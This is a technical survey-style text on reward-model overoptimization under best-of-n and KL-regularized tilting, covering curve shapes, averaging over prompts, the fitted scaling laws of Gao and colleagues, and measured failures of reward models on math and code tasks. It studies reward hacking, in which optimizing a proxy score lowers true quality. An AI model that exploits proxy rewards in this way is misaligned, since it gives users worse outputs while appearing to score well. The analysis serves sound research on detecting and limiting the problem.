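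The Laplace case also shows that another theorem of Kwa and colleagues is missing a condition. Under the theorem, weakening the KL penalty drives true reward to infinity if the error and true reward are independent and light-tailed and true reward is unbounded. Their definition of light tails includes Laplace error, but with that error true reward stays below m(1/b) until β reaches 1/b, and from then on no optimal policy exists. The theorem holds if the averages of exp(βε) and exp(βR) are also finite at every β.

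Kwa and colleagues point out that independent, light-tailed errors don't explain the overoptimization that Gao and colleagues measured. Their own checks suggested that open reward models have light tails, so they attribute the overoptimization to errors that depend on true reward. Another explanation is possible under best-of-n, because a light tail determines only where Q ends. A light-tailed error that isn't log-concave can still bend Q at lower proxy scores.

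### Errors that depend on true reward

Dependence between true reward and error does not always bend Q. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) let the two be jointly Gaussian. If true reward has variance a, the error has variance b, and their covariance is c, then G is a straight line with slope (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), so Q has no turning points. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true reward varies more than the error, which makes the slope positive. Without that assumption the slope can be negative, in which case more optimization lowers true reward from the start. For example, the slope is −0.25 when a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5.

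The paper's second example combines dependence with a heavy tail. True reward g has an exponential distribution with mean 1. Given g, the error exceeds x with probability exp(−g(xᵏ − 1)) for x ≥ 1, so worse responses tend to have larger errors. Among responses whose error exceeds x, the average true reward is x⁻ᵏ. For errors above 10, this is 0.1 if k = 1 and 0.01 if k = 2. As x grows, this average falls toward zero, the minimum true reward. It falls faster when k is larger, even though the error then has a lighter tail.

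Heavy tails aren't necessary for this kind of harm. Suppose the error is Gaussian with mean zero, but its standard deviation σ(r) depends on true reward. The log-density of score s at reward level r is

−s²/(2σ(r)²) + sr/σ(r)² − r²/(2σ(r)²) − log σ(r), plus a constant.

At very high scores the first term dominates, and it depends on r only through σ(r). Gui and colleagues prove that if a single reward level has the largest spread, Q approaches that level. So if the proxy is noisiest on the worst responses, best-of-n ends up at the worst reward level, which is worse than a random draw.

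The simulation used a true reward uniform between −1.73 and 1.73 and an error whose spread shrank as true reward grew. In four of six settings, true reward clearly fell from its peak within 512 samples. In the worst one, it peaked at n = 4 and then dropped by 1.94, to below the base average of 0. In another of the four, the proxy still had a rank accuracy of 0.83, so ranking most responses well did not prevent the fall.

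The effect of noise depends on which end of the reward scale is noisier, as well as on the size of the noise. If the proxy multiplies true reward by a random factor, S = R(1 + ε), the spread is proportional to |R|. Best-of-n then ends at the worst reward level if that level is farther from zero than the best one. If the two are equally far from zero, the term sr/σ(r)² makes best-of-n end at the best level.

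In an example from Kwa and colleagues, the curve has more turns than they noticed. True reward has a standard normal distribution, and the error is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 4 when true reward is between −1 and 1 and zero otherwise, so the proxy is right on average at every reward level. They state that the average true reward above a score threshold returns to 0 as the threshold rises, but the correct limit is 1. The highest scores come almost entirely from responses with true reward between −1 and 1. Within that band the error is Gaussian and independent of true reward, so as the threshold rises, the responses above it increasingly have true reward close to 1.

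On the way to that limit, G rises to 0.91 at a score of about 1.75, where many responses have no error. It falls to 0.29 near a score of 4, where most responses have large errors, and then rises again. The lower half of the curve is a mirror image of the upper half, so Q has four turning points. Under best-of-n, true reward climbs from 0 to about 0.61 at n = 6, falls to 0.34 near n = 80, and then recovers slowly to 0.41 at n = 1,000.

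### Right and wrong answers

When true reward is 0 or 1, we can describe any error, dependent or not, by two densities of the score: p₁ for correct responses and p₀ for incorrect ones. Bayes' rule in odds form gives

logit Q = logit μ + log(p₁(s)/p₀(s)),

where s is the score at the chosen quantile. The base rate μ adds the same constant everywhere, so Q turns at the same scores whatever the base rate. It does affect the height of Q. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates this with a medical test whose positive result is 19 times as likely in someone with the condition. If only 1% of people have it, a positive result still leaves the chance at 16%. In the same way, a score that is 19 times as common among correct answers may still belong mostly to wrong ones.

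If the scores in both classes are Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₀, the log ratio is quadratic:

log(p₁/p₀) = log(σ₀/σ₁) − (s − μ₁)²/(2σ₁²) + (s − μ₀)²/(2σ₀²).

Q has at most one turning point, because a quadratic turns only once, and if the two spreads are equal, the squared terms cancel and leave a straight line. Q has a peak if incorrect responses have the larger spread and a valley if correct ones do. V also has at most one turning point.

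This fills a gap in the classification of Yano and colleagues, which is based only on the two ends of the accuracy curve. With Gaussian scores, the two ends determine the whole shape, and accuracy rises and then falls exactly when correct responses have the higher mean score and incorrect responses have the larger spread.

To estimate where the fall begins, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the highest of n Gaussian scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 log n) standard deviations. Setting the highest score among correct responses equal to the highest among incorrect ones gives

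n* = exp((μ₁ − μ₀)² / (2(σ₀ − σ₁)²)).

With a mean gap of 1 and spreads of 1 for correct and 1.5 for incorrect responses, n* is e², or about 7.4. We can check this against the exact accuracy at a base rate of 0.5:

| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.500 | 0.605 | 0.636 | 0.645 | 0.647 | 0.646 | 0.643 |

The best n is 5, and 7 is less than half a percentage point worse. The true optimum depends on the base rate, which the formula ignores. At a base rate of 0.1, the best n is 7. Yano and colleagues describe n* as a crossover scale and don't claim it is the exact optimum.

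The formula also gives a stopping rule that needs no correctness labels. The rule fits two Gaussians to the scores drawn so far and treats the one with the higher mean as the correct responses. If the other Gaussian is wider, it stops once n reaches the estimated n*. Like any rule based on two Gaussians, it allows for only one turn.

### Mixtures and several turns

A proxy may have more than one weakness. Suppose it overrates two kinds of flawed response, one more strongly than the other, and some good responses score between them. Here is an invented example with five groups, in which scores within each group are Gaussian with standard deviation 1:

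| Group | Share | Mean score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistakes | 90% | 0 | No |
| Good answers | 9% | 3 | Yes |
| Answers with the first flaw | 0.9% | 6 | No |
| Excellent answers | 0.09% | 9 | Yes |
| Answers with the second flaw | 0.01% | 12 | No |

Q has three turning points. It rises from near 0 to 0.98 at a score of about 3.8, falls to 0.02 at 6.8, rises to 0.98 again at 9.8, and then falls back toward 0. The first peak is near the 97th percentile and the second near the 99.97th.

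We can predict the limit of three without plotting the curve. If we expand the square in the Gaussian density of a group with mean m, we get exp(ms/σ²) times factors that depend only on m or only on s. So as the score s rises, the mix of groups changes exactly as it would under exponential tilting with proxy reward m and β = s/σ². By the earlier result for tilting, Q cannot have more turning points than the list of true rewards in order of mean score. That list is 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which has three turning points.

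The groups are far enough apart for both peaks to survive in the best-of-n curve:

| n | 1 | 29 | 300 | 2,800 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.09 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Accuracy eventually approaches 0, because the second flaw has the highest scores.

More noise can remove the extra turns, but the resulting curve is much less useful. If we raise the standard deviation within each group from 1 to 3 (the distance between neighboring means), the groups overlap so much that Q has a single peak, with a height of only 0.49.

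Q can have several turning points even when the error is independent of true reward. Suppose the proxy gives 1 point for a correct answer and adds a bonus of 5 points for one irrelevant feature or 10 for another, plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. Right and wrong answers are equally likely to have these features. From lowest score to highest, the groups are wrong, right, wrong, right, wrong and right, so Q has four turning points. Each further bonus of this kind adds two more. Q still ends at 1 because the error has light tails, but the error's density has three separate bumps and is not log-concave.

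## Averaging over prompts can create new peaks

A published true-reward curve is usually an average over hundreds of prompts, and an average of single-peaked curves can have several peaks. The published curve may therefore change direction more often than any single prompt's curve. How many times it can do so depends on whether all prompts share the same kernel, meaning the same weights at each strength of optimization.

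### Best-of-n uses the same kernel for every prompt

Let Q_x be the calibration curve of prompt x. The winner's quantile has density n uⁿ⁻¹ whatever the prompt, so averaging over prompts gives

V̄(n) = ∫₀¹ Q̄(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du,

where Q̄(u) is the average of Q_x(u). As Gui and colleagues point out, the shape-transfer theorem then applies to the averages, and V̄ has no more turning points than Q̄. This assumes that the set of prompts is the same at every n. If some prompts have smaller pools of responses and drop out at large n, the change in the mix can itself create a turn.

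The quantiles must come from within each prompt, because a curve based on raw scores pooled across prompts can mislead. Suppose an easy prompt has two equally likely responses with scores 5 and 6, which are correct with probability 0.9 and 0.8. A hard prompt has two equally likely responses with scores 1 and 2, which are correct with probability 0.3 and 0.2. Across both prompts, the responses with high scores are more likely to be correct. But within each prompt the higher-scoring response is less likely to be correct, so best-of-n only lowers accuracy.

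Averaging can also give Q̄ turning points that no single Q_x has. In the example with two windows, suppose instead that half the prompts have correct responses only between the 90th and 99th percentiles, and the other half only between the 99.9th and 99.99th. Every response in a prompt's window is correct. The first group's accuracy has a single peak at n = 25, and the second group's has one near n = 2,560. Their average is half the earlier curve, with peaks of 0.36 near n = 26 and 0.35 near n = 2,560, and a valley of 0.14 between them.

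The groups don't even need peaks of their own. Here is a pair in which one group only gains from more samples and the other only loses:

| Percentile of the response | Chance correct, first group | Chance correct, second group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 90 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 90 to 99 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 99 to 99.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 99.9 to 99.99 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Above 99.99 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

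The average accuracy rises to 0.68 at n = 26, falls to 0.57 near n = 270, and rises again to 0.67 near n = 2,560. Any curve of bounded variation is the sum of a rising curve and a falling one, so two groups of this kind can give Q̄ any number of turning points.

### Tilting on raw scores uses a different kernel for each prompt

Under exponential tilting, the normalizer Z_x(β) is the average of exp(βr) over the base policy's responses to prompt x. As before, adding a constant to all of a prompt's scores leaves the tilted policy unchanged. Multiplying them by c has the same effect as multiplying β by c for that prompt alone. Prompts whose score distributions differ only by a constant therefore share a kernel, but prompts whose scores have different spreads do not. At the same β, the tilted policy may still be close to the base policy on one prompt while returning the top-scoring response almost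 every time on another.

Suppose there are four groups of prompts, and each prompt has two equally likely responses. The proxy gap d is the difference between their proxy rewards, so the tilted policy chooses the higher-scoring response with probability σ(dβ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function. The weighted true gap is the true reward of the higher-scoring response minus that of the lower-scoring one, multiplied by the group's share of prompts. Let the proxy gaps be 100, 10, 1 and 0.1, and the weighted true gaps +2, −2, +2 and −1. If the lower-scoring responses all have true reward 0, the average is

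V(β) = 2σ(100β) − 2σ(10β) + 2σ(β) − σ(0.1β).

Each group's curve only rises or only falls. But V starts at 0.5, peaks near 1.29 at β ≈ 0.04, dips to 0.72 near β = 0.4, peaks again near 1.37 at β ≈ 4.5, and then approaches 1. Plotting V against the average KL divergence would not remove either peak, because the divergence rises with β.

The slopes show why V keeps turning:

| β | Gap 100 | Gap 10 | Gap 1 | Gap 0.1 | Slope of V |
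|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +39.3 | −4.99 | +0.50 | −0.025 | +34.8 |
| 0.1 | +0.009 | −3.93 | +0.50 | −0.025 | −3.4 |
| 1 | 0.000 | −0.001 | +0.39 | −0.025 | +0.37 |
| 10 | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.0001 | −0.020 | −0.020 |

The covariance formula for tilting implies that a group of prompts stops contributing to the slope once its policy almost always returns the same response. This happens first for the group with the widest proxy gap. The next group then determines the slope, which changes sign because that group's true gap has the opposite sign.

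Descartes' rule still applies, but its limit on the number of crossings is much looser. Putting the four fractions over a common denominator gives a sum of 16 exponentials, whose exponents are sums of proxy gaps from different groups. The rule allows up to eight crossings of the level 1.2, while V crosses it only four times.

Using within-prompt quantiles as the proxy reward restores a shared kernel. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) used quantiles in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* for a different reason, to train a model directly toward the tilted policy, which requires knowing the normalizer Z_x. They calculated that a reasonable estimate of Z_x would take about 10⁴⁰ samples if raw rewards had a standard normal distribution and β = 10. With continuous scores, the quantiles are uniform for every prompt, so Z_x is always (exp(β) − 1)/β. Their method raised an 8-billion-parameter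 Llama model's average pass rate on LeetCode programming problems from 20.9% to 32.7%.

With this normalizer, the average true-reward curve again has no more turning points than Q̄. In the four-group example, the two quantiles of each prompt are 0.5 apart, so V becomes σ(β/2), which rises steadily from 0.5 to 1. Both peaks disappear, but V no longer reaches its previous best value of 1.37. Tilting on raw scores reached that value at β ≈ 4.5 because it had by then acted fully on two of the helpful groups and only slightly on one of the harmful ones.

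### When a sum keeps a single peak

Suppose prompt A's curve peaks at a lower setting than prompt B's. Both curves rise before A's peak and fall after B's, so their average can only have extra peaks or dips between the two peaks, where A's curve is falling and B's is still rising.

Whether the average can have more than one peak depends on the ratio of B's gain to A's loss in that range. If the ratio never rises, then once A's losses outweigh B's gains, they always will, and the average has a single peak. If the ratio rises somewhere, we can choose the shares of the two prompts so that losses outweigh gains before the rise but not after it, which makes the average fall and later climb.

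Quah and Strulovici (2012), in *Aggregating the Single Crossing Property*, call this condition signed-ratio monotonicity. They state it for functions that cross zero at most once, from negative to positive, such as minus the slope of a single-peaked curve. For two such functions f and g, it requires that wherever g(s) < 0 < f(s),

−g(s)/f(s) ≥ −g(s′)/f(s′) for every s′ > s,

and the same with f and g exchanged. They prove that this is necessary and sufficient for every sum of f and g with non-negative weights to have the same single crossing. For a larger family of functions, it is enough to check every pair.

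Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025), in *Comparative Risk Attitude and the Aggregation of Single-Crossing*, point out that the printed theorem for families omits the condition that each function must itself cross zero at most once. Without it, a prompt with two peaks would meet the theorem's other conditions. The ratio condition applies only at settings where one slope is positive and the other is negative, which never happens when a prompt is compared with a copy of itself.

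The two groups with far-apart windows fail the condition because the ratio of the second group's gain to the first group's loss from one more sample rises. It is 0.15 at n = 50, 0.22 at n = 100, 1.0 at n = 270 and about 640 at n = 1,000. With equal shares, the average starts to climb again when the ratio passes 1, so the valley is near n = 270. In the four-group example, the groups with proxy gaps of 10 and 1 also fail, because their ratio rises from 0.1 at β = 0 to more than 400 at β = 1.

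Suppose instead that one group's window runs from the 90th to the 95th percentile and the other's from the 97th to the 99th. The groups peak at n = 13 and n = 54. Between the peaks the ratio only falls, from 1.4 at n = 20 to 0.7 at n = 30 and 0.15 at n = 50, so the groups' average has a single peak whatever share of the prompts each group makes up.

Choi and Smith express a similar condition in terms of risk aversion, which for a smooth curve measures how quickly the slope shrinks relative to its size. One prompt's gains must shrink at least as fast as another's losses. This holds if every prompt's curve is concave on the same axis, because gains then shrink while losses grow. It tends to fail when falling curves flatten out. Once accuracy on one prompt has dropped to zero, it can't fall further, so even small gains on another prompt can raise the average again.

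If all prompts peak at the same setting, the condition holds because no prompt gains while another loses. By the earlier result for two very narrow windows, two prompts whose correct responses each lie in one such window satisfy the condition exactly when their best values of n differ by a factor of at most about 5.83. Checking pairs is enough, so any number of these prompts, in any proportions, will average to a single peak if all their best values of n are within that factor of each other. Curves of other shapes have other limits, and two curves that peak close together can still produce a small dip when averaged if one of them falls unevenly between the peaks.

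### One setting for all prompts, or several

With several groups, even the best single setting can be far from the best achievable result:

| Example | Best single setting | Best setting for each group |
|---|---|---|
| Two groups with one window each | 0.36 | 0.70 |
| One group gains, one loses | 0.68 | Nearly 1 |
| Four groups under tilting | 1.37 | 2.5 |

In the tilting example, choosing β separately for each group of prompts means using a very large β where the true gap is positive and β = 0 where it is negative. The highest peak of the average curve would give only one β for both groups. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune might not find that peak, because the average curve has three points of zero slope.

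The best single setting can also depend strongly on the mix of prompts. In the first example, the best n is 26 if each group makes up half the prompts. If the first group's share drops to 48%, the best n jumps to about 2,560. A team that tuned n on one set of prompts could end up with a value a hundred times too small for a very similar set.

Such jumps are closely related to extra peaks. *Quasi‑Concavity, Convexity of Optimal Actions, and the Local Single‑Crossing Property* (Chen, 2026) studies a decision-maker who is unsure which of several states of the world is true. Its result also applies to prompts if we replace the states with groups of prompts and the decision-maker's beliefs with the groups' shares. It covers a finite number of groups with smooth curves, and settings from the earliest group peak to the latest. On this range, the average is single-peaked for every mix exactly when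 no mix has two equally good best settings with worse ones between them.

Some methods already choose n separately for each prompt, but mainly to save computation. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) observes that some prompts yield a strong candidate after a few samples while others need more. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) treats the choice of n as a trade-off between expected reward and the resources used for generation. In both, the reward is the reward model's score, whose expected maximum never falls as n grows. Stopping early based on this score could avoid some overoptimization by chance, but it can't locate a peak in true reward.

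Finding that peak requires true rewards for a sample of responses. When the average over all prompts has more than one peak, Gui and colleagues recommend plotting average true reward by rank for individual prompts or groups. The overall average can't show whether choosing n separately for each prompt or group would help. Suppose every prompt had correct responses half the time in both the 90–99 and 99.9–99.99 windows and never elsewhere. Q̄ and V̄ would be the same as for the two groups with one window each. But choosing n by prompt could not raise accuracy above 0.36, because all prompts would be alike, whereas for the two groups it reaches 0.70.

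Gui and colleagues found a real case of groups that behave differently. They used the Eurus-7B reward model to rank 32 answers to each problem in MBPP+, a set of Python programming tasks. Across all the models that wrote answers, the four top-ranked answers were 1.4 percentage points less accurate than average. The top four were 13.0 points more accurate than average for answers by Llama 3 8B, but 12.7 points less accurate for answers by Claude 3 Haiku. Accuracy fell from its peak to n = 32 by 1.1 points for Llama and 17.8 points for Claude. The five other reward models whose top-ranked programs were worse than average also showed opposite effects for different models' answers.

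They also tested separate limits on n for 65 combinations of reward model and task. For each combination, they used half the data to decide whether to limit n and at what value, and the other half to measure the result. Accuracy was 0.85 percentage points higher on average than when always using best-of-32. In the six combinations where the top-ranked answers were worse than average, it was 9.2 points higher.

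Using a single setting for soft selection can involve similar compromises. Khattar and colleagues tried four inverse temperatures for soft best-of-n in their robot experiments, with 75 candidates per choice. Moderate values improved the results under both kinds of distorted physics. When the errors were instead random noise in the robot's output, the best reported value raised the safe completion rate only from 44.5% to 45.8%. No single value gave both the most safe completions and the fewest safety violations under every type of error.

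Very small groups make the rank profiles unreliable. With right-or-wrong rewards, a single prompt's profile is a list of zeros and ones that may change direction dozens of times by chance. Averaging over similar prompts reduces this noise, but we must also be able to identify the groups without knowing the true rewards, for instance by task or by the model that writes the responses, so that we can tell which setting a new prompt should get.

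## Measured best-of-n curves and the formulas fitted to them

Researchers estimate the true-reward curve from a limited number of prompts and responses, so either noise or the proxy can make the measured curve change direction. To count its peaks, we need to know how large the noise is at each n.

### Estimating the curve from a fixed pool

The finite-pool estimate introduced earlier, V̂(n), averages the result of best-of-n over every choice of n responses from a pool of K. Let rⱼ be the true reward of the response with the jth-lowest proxy score, averaged over prompts. The list r₁, …, r_K is the rank profile, a noisy version of the calibration curve. When proxy scores tie, each tied response gets the group's average true reward.

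Gui and colleagues derive the estimated value of one more sample:

V̂(n+1) − V̂(n) = Σⱼ [C(j, n)/C(K, n)] · [(K − j)/(K − n)] · (rⱼ₊₁ − rⱼ).

The first factor is the probability that the first n draws all rank at or below j, and the second is the probability that, given this, the next draw ranks above j. Their product is the finite-pool version of uⁿ(1 − u). In the earlier pool of five, with true rewards 0, 0, 1, 1 and 0, the profile rises after rank 2 and falls after rank 4. Adding a second sample raises V̂ by 0.3 through the rise and lowers it by 0.2 through the fall, for a net gain of 0.1. Adding a third raises it by 0.1 and lowers it by 0.2, for a net loss of 0.1.

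V̂ never has more turning points than the rank profile, because the binomial coefficients C(j, n) form a totally positive matrix. The determinant of each square submatrix equals the number of sets of non-crossing paths on a grid, so it can't be negative.

The limit rarely rules out extra peaks, because noise adds turns to the measured profile. A random ordering of K distinct values has 2(K − 2)/3 turning points on average, or about 169 for K = 256. The measured profile will zigzag in this way wherever Q is nearly flat compared with the noise. The theorem is more useful for tracing a turn already seen in V̂ back to the ranks that cause it. We can then check whether the same ranks cause a turn in a different set of prompts.

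### How noise spreads along the curve

At the largest values of n, V̂(n) depends on very few responses. The top-ranked response has weight n/K, and for n well above 1 each lower rank has about 1 − n/K times the weight of the rank above it. If the rewards at different ranks have independent noise of equal size, V̂(n) is about as precise as a plain average of 2K/n − 1 responses per prompt. With K = 256, this is 31 responses at n = 16, 7 at n = 64, 3 at n = 128 and 1 at n = 256.

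Estimates at different n are also correlated, because they reuse the same responses. Under the same assumption, and as long as n is small compared with K, the correlation is about 0.94 between the estimates at n and 2n, and about 0.57 between those at n and 10n. A few lucky responses near the top therefore raise V̂ over a wide range of n, which looks like a smooth bump, so the smoothness of a plotted curve doesn't show that a second peak is real.

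Choosing the peak from the data can also exaggerate the fall from the peak to the end of the curve. Even if V is completely flat, the highest estimate is at least as high as the last one, so the measured fall can't be negative. An ordinary 95% interval for the fall is calculated as if the peak had been chosen in advance, so it would exclude zero too often.

A simultaneous interval allows for choosing the peak after seeing the estimates. Gui and colleagues resample the prompts 2,000 times, keeping all the responses to a prompt together. In each resample, they measure how many standard errors each difference between two points on the curve moves from its original estimate, and they keep the largest movement. The 95th percentile of these maxima replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96. This multiplier would be 2.80 for ten independent differences and is smaller for correlated ones. Gui and colleagues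 count a fall as supported only if the simultaneous interval for the drop from the highest estimate to the estimate at the largest n lies above zero.

This test can confirm that a curve falls after a peak, but not that it has a second peak. To confirm a second peak, we would need three values n₁ < n₂ < n₃ with V(n₂) clearly below both V(n₁) and V(n₃), and intervals that account for how all three were chosen. None of the main results below includes such a test.

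### Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiment

Measuring overoptimization with human judgments would take a very large number of comparisons, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a fixed reward model in place of the humans. This gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on following instructions. In each pair of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They generated 100,000 of these comparisons, held back a tenth for validation, and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters.

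The base policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. Gao and colleagues optimized it against each proxy by best-of-n and by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score as optimization increased. They rescaled the gold scores so that those of the base policy's responses had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.

Averaged over many prompts, the gold score rose and then fell. With d = √KL as the measure of optimization, they fitted

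R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method, and this β is unrelated to the strength of exponential tilting. Setting the slope of each formula to zero gives its peak:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Position of the peak, d | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
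| Height of the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Return to the base policy's average, d | α/β | exp(α/β) |

The fitted gain from best-of-n falls back to zero at four times the KL divergence of the peak, while the gain from reinforcement learning does so at e², or about 7.4, times. The maximum gold score for best-of-n is α²/(4β). One caption in the paper instead gives the maximum as α/(2β), which is the position of the peak.

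Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. The formula also predicted the results well when they later ran an experiment up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for every proxy size. Larger proxies had a smaller β under both methods, so their gold scores fell more slowly. A larger base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as the smaller policy's.

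Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely did better than chance, whatever their size. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes over the same ones did not.

### What a good fit can and can't rule out

For any positive α and β, both formulas have only one peak because their slopes always decrease as d grows. The same is true of the alternatives that Gao and colleagues tried for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log(1 + d)) and d(α − βd^γ). They preferred the published reinforcement learning formula because it extrapolated better or needed fewer parameters, although its slope is infinite at d = 0.

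Such a formula can closely fit a curve that has two peaks. For example, the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = 0.25 has one peak, of height 1, at d = 2 (n ≈ 147). Subtracting 0.05 cos(2π(d − 2)) between d = 1.25 and d = 2.75 produces a curve with two peaks of height 1.00, near n = 35 and n = 830, and a valley of 0.95 between them at n ≈ 147. The original formula still explains 99% of the variance in this new curve when it is measured at evenly spaced values of d from 0 to 3.2.

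The extension to n = 60,000 is better evidence than the fit, because a large second rise in that range would have made the prediction fail. A rise as small as the one in this example might have gone unnoticed.

The formulas also can't describe a plateau. Both fall without limit as d grows, but the average gold score under best-of-n can't fall below the lowest gold score of any response. The fitted decline can therefore hold only over a limited range. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, for which the proxy's scores are less reliable.

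Single questions behave much less regularly than the average. One question in the study was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The winning responses and their gold scores were:

| n | Winning response | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A confused passage about mussels | −0.52 |
| 3 | A sentence about a pipe | −0.02 |
| 10 | "A sponge" | 0.48 |
| 30 | A sentence about stirring liquid | −0.15 |
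| 100 to 1,000 | A sentence about a tornado | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A sentence about a bore hole | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A sentence about a pothole | 0.55 |

The gold score rises, falls and rises again, but the table shows only one winner at each n. To find V for this question, we would have to average over many sets of n responses, and the average could have a single peak. The gold score is also an imperfect measure, since the gold model scored the pothole higher than the sponge.

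### Simulations and math problems

Later studies measured best-of-n curves on several other datasets. Gui and colleagues used math problems and PPE, a public benchmark for reward models. Khalaf and colleagues used instructions from AlpacaFarm, a framework for simulating human feedback. Yano and colleagues used repeated answers to math, proof and coding problems. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used prompts written by users of LMArena, a chatbot comparison site.

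| Data | Responses per prompt | Prompts | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 and GSM8K | 256 | 500 and 1,319 | Correct answer |
| PPE | 32 | About 510 per task | Correct answer |
| AlpacaFarm | 12,600 | 800 | Gold reward model |
| LMArena | 8,192 | 128 | Gold reward model |
| Repeated answers | 10,000 | 2,878 pairs of a problem and a model | Correct answer |

Gui and colleagues also simulated 162 combinations of three true-reward distributions, nine kinds of error and six correlations between proxy and true reward. For each combination, they drew 20,000 sets of 512 responses and estimated V at 18 values of n:

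| True reward | Supported fall | Highest at n = 512 | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24 | 20 | 10 |
| 0 or 1 | 28 | 7 | 19 |
| Gaussian | 17 | 31 | 6 |

The inconclusive cases show how easily noise produces a peak in an estimated curve. Laplace errors never make Q fall, so the true curve cannot have a peak. With a uniform true reward, five of the six estimated curves for Laplace errors still peaked before n = 512, but none of these peaks passed the simultaneous test.

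The simulations were poorly suited to finding second peaks. For instance, V can have only one peak with a 0/1 reward and a Student-t error, as in the earlier Cauchy example. The three labels also depend only on the highest and last estimates, so a curve with two peaks and a final fall would count as an ordinary fall.

For the math problems, the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated the answers, and four reward models scored them, either with the question or without it. There were 16 curves in total, and 13 peaked before n = 256. In 12 of those 13, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 percentage points after the peak, and the interval for the fall included zero.

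The exception was the 8-billion-parameter Tulu-3 reward model on MATH-500 when it was given only the answers. Accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6.0 points lower at n = 256 (interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The rank profile also turned down at the highest ranks. The 1% of answers that Tulu scored highest were 3.1 points less accurate than average, compared with 5.4 points more accurate than average when the question was included.

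Hiding the question does not fully explain this failure. When Gui and colleagues kept the usual format but replaced each question with "[Question omitted]", the supported fall in accuracy disappeared, and Tulu's top answers were again more accurate than average. The answer-only format had also moved the answer into the user's message, and this change of role may have made the reward model's scores less reliable. When the researchers instead paired each answer with the wrong question, accuracy peaked at n = 16 and then fell by 1.0 point, which was within the noise.

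When the data don't support a fall after the peak, the peak's estimated position can depend heavily on the method. Computed from the exact ranks, Tulu's accuracy with the question included was highest at n = 68. Methods that smoothed the data first put the peak between n = 6 and n = 45. In the answer-only case, where the data did support a fall, every method put the peak at n = 3 or 4.

A modest second peak would have been hard to see in these data, where the intervals for the falls extended 0.7 to 2.8 points on either side of the estimate. If Q rises and falls once for every tenfold change in 1 − u, the smoothing described earlier would shrink a 30-point difference between its peaks and valleys to less than 2 points in V. Smoothing shrinks slower swings less, but if each cycle spans a factor of 100, little more than one cycle fits between n = 1 and n = 256.

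### Failures in code and the effect of a cap

PPE provides 32 responses to each prompt from four 2024 language models, on five tasks covering math, science, general knowledge, programming and instruction-following. Gui and colleagues applied 13 reward models to each task, giving the 65 combinations mentioned earlier. In six of these, the four top-ranked responses were less accurate than average, and all six were on MBPP+, the Python programming task.

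In their test of limits on n, Gui and colleagues set a cap only if the four top-ranked responses were less accurate than average in the half of the data used for the decision. The cap was the best of eight values of n from 1 to 32. They then exchanged the roles of the two halves. The results for the six code combinations, in percentage points, were:

| Reward model | Best n | Fall from best n to n = 32 | Gain from the cap on held-out data (95% interval) |
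|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 2 | 5.9 | 5.9 (2.4 to 9.3) |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 2 | 4.3 | 3.9 (0.1 to 7.8) |
| Starling-7B | 1 | 16.5 | 16.5 (12.8 to 20.2) |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 (0.2 to 8.8) |
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 17.1 | 17.1 (13.2 to 21.3) |
| Nemotron-340B | 1 | 7.6 | 7.6 (3.0 to 11.9) |

Four of the curves were highest at n = 1, so any selection by the reward model made results worse. The other two peaked at n = 2, and of these, only Eurus had a statistically supported fall after its peak. The gains for Skywork-Llama and InternLM2-1.8B were no longer statistically supported after correction for the number of combinations tested.

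The average gain of 0.85 points over all 65 combinations comes almost entirely from these six code combinations, since 6 × 9.24/65 is 0.85. The cap is therefore mainly useful for protecting against a rare but severe failure. Soft selection among all 32 responses, with its strength also chosen on one half of the data, gained 0.68 points overall and 9.16 in the same six combinations. The difference between the two methods over all 65 was within the noise.

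Gui and colleagues found that rank accuracy predicted which halves of the data would clearly benefit from a cap almost as well as the accuracy of the top four did. Rank accuracy is a simpler measure of how well the reward model orders responses overall. Given one half that clearly benefits and one that doesn't, the accuracy of the top four ranks them correctly 98.3% of the time, and rank accuracy does so 97.2% of the time. Only nine of the 130 halves clearly benefited, which is too few to tell which measure predicts better.

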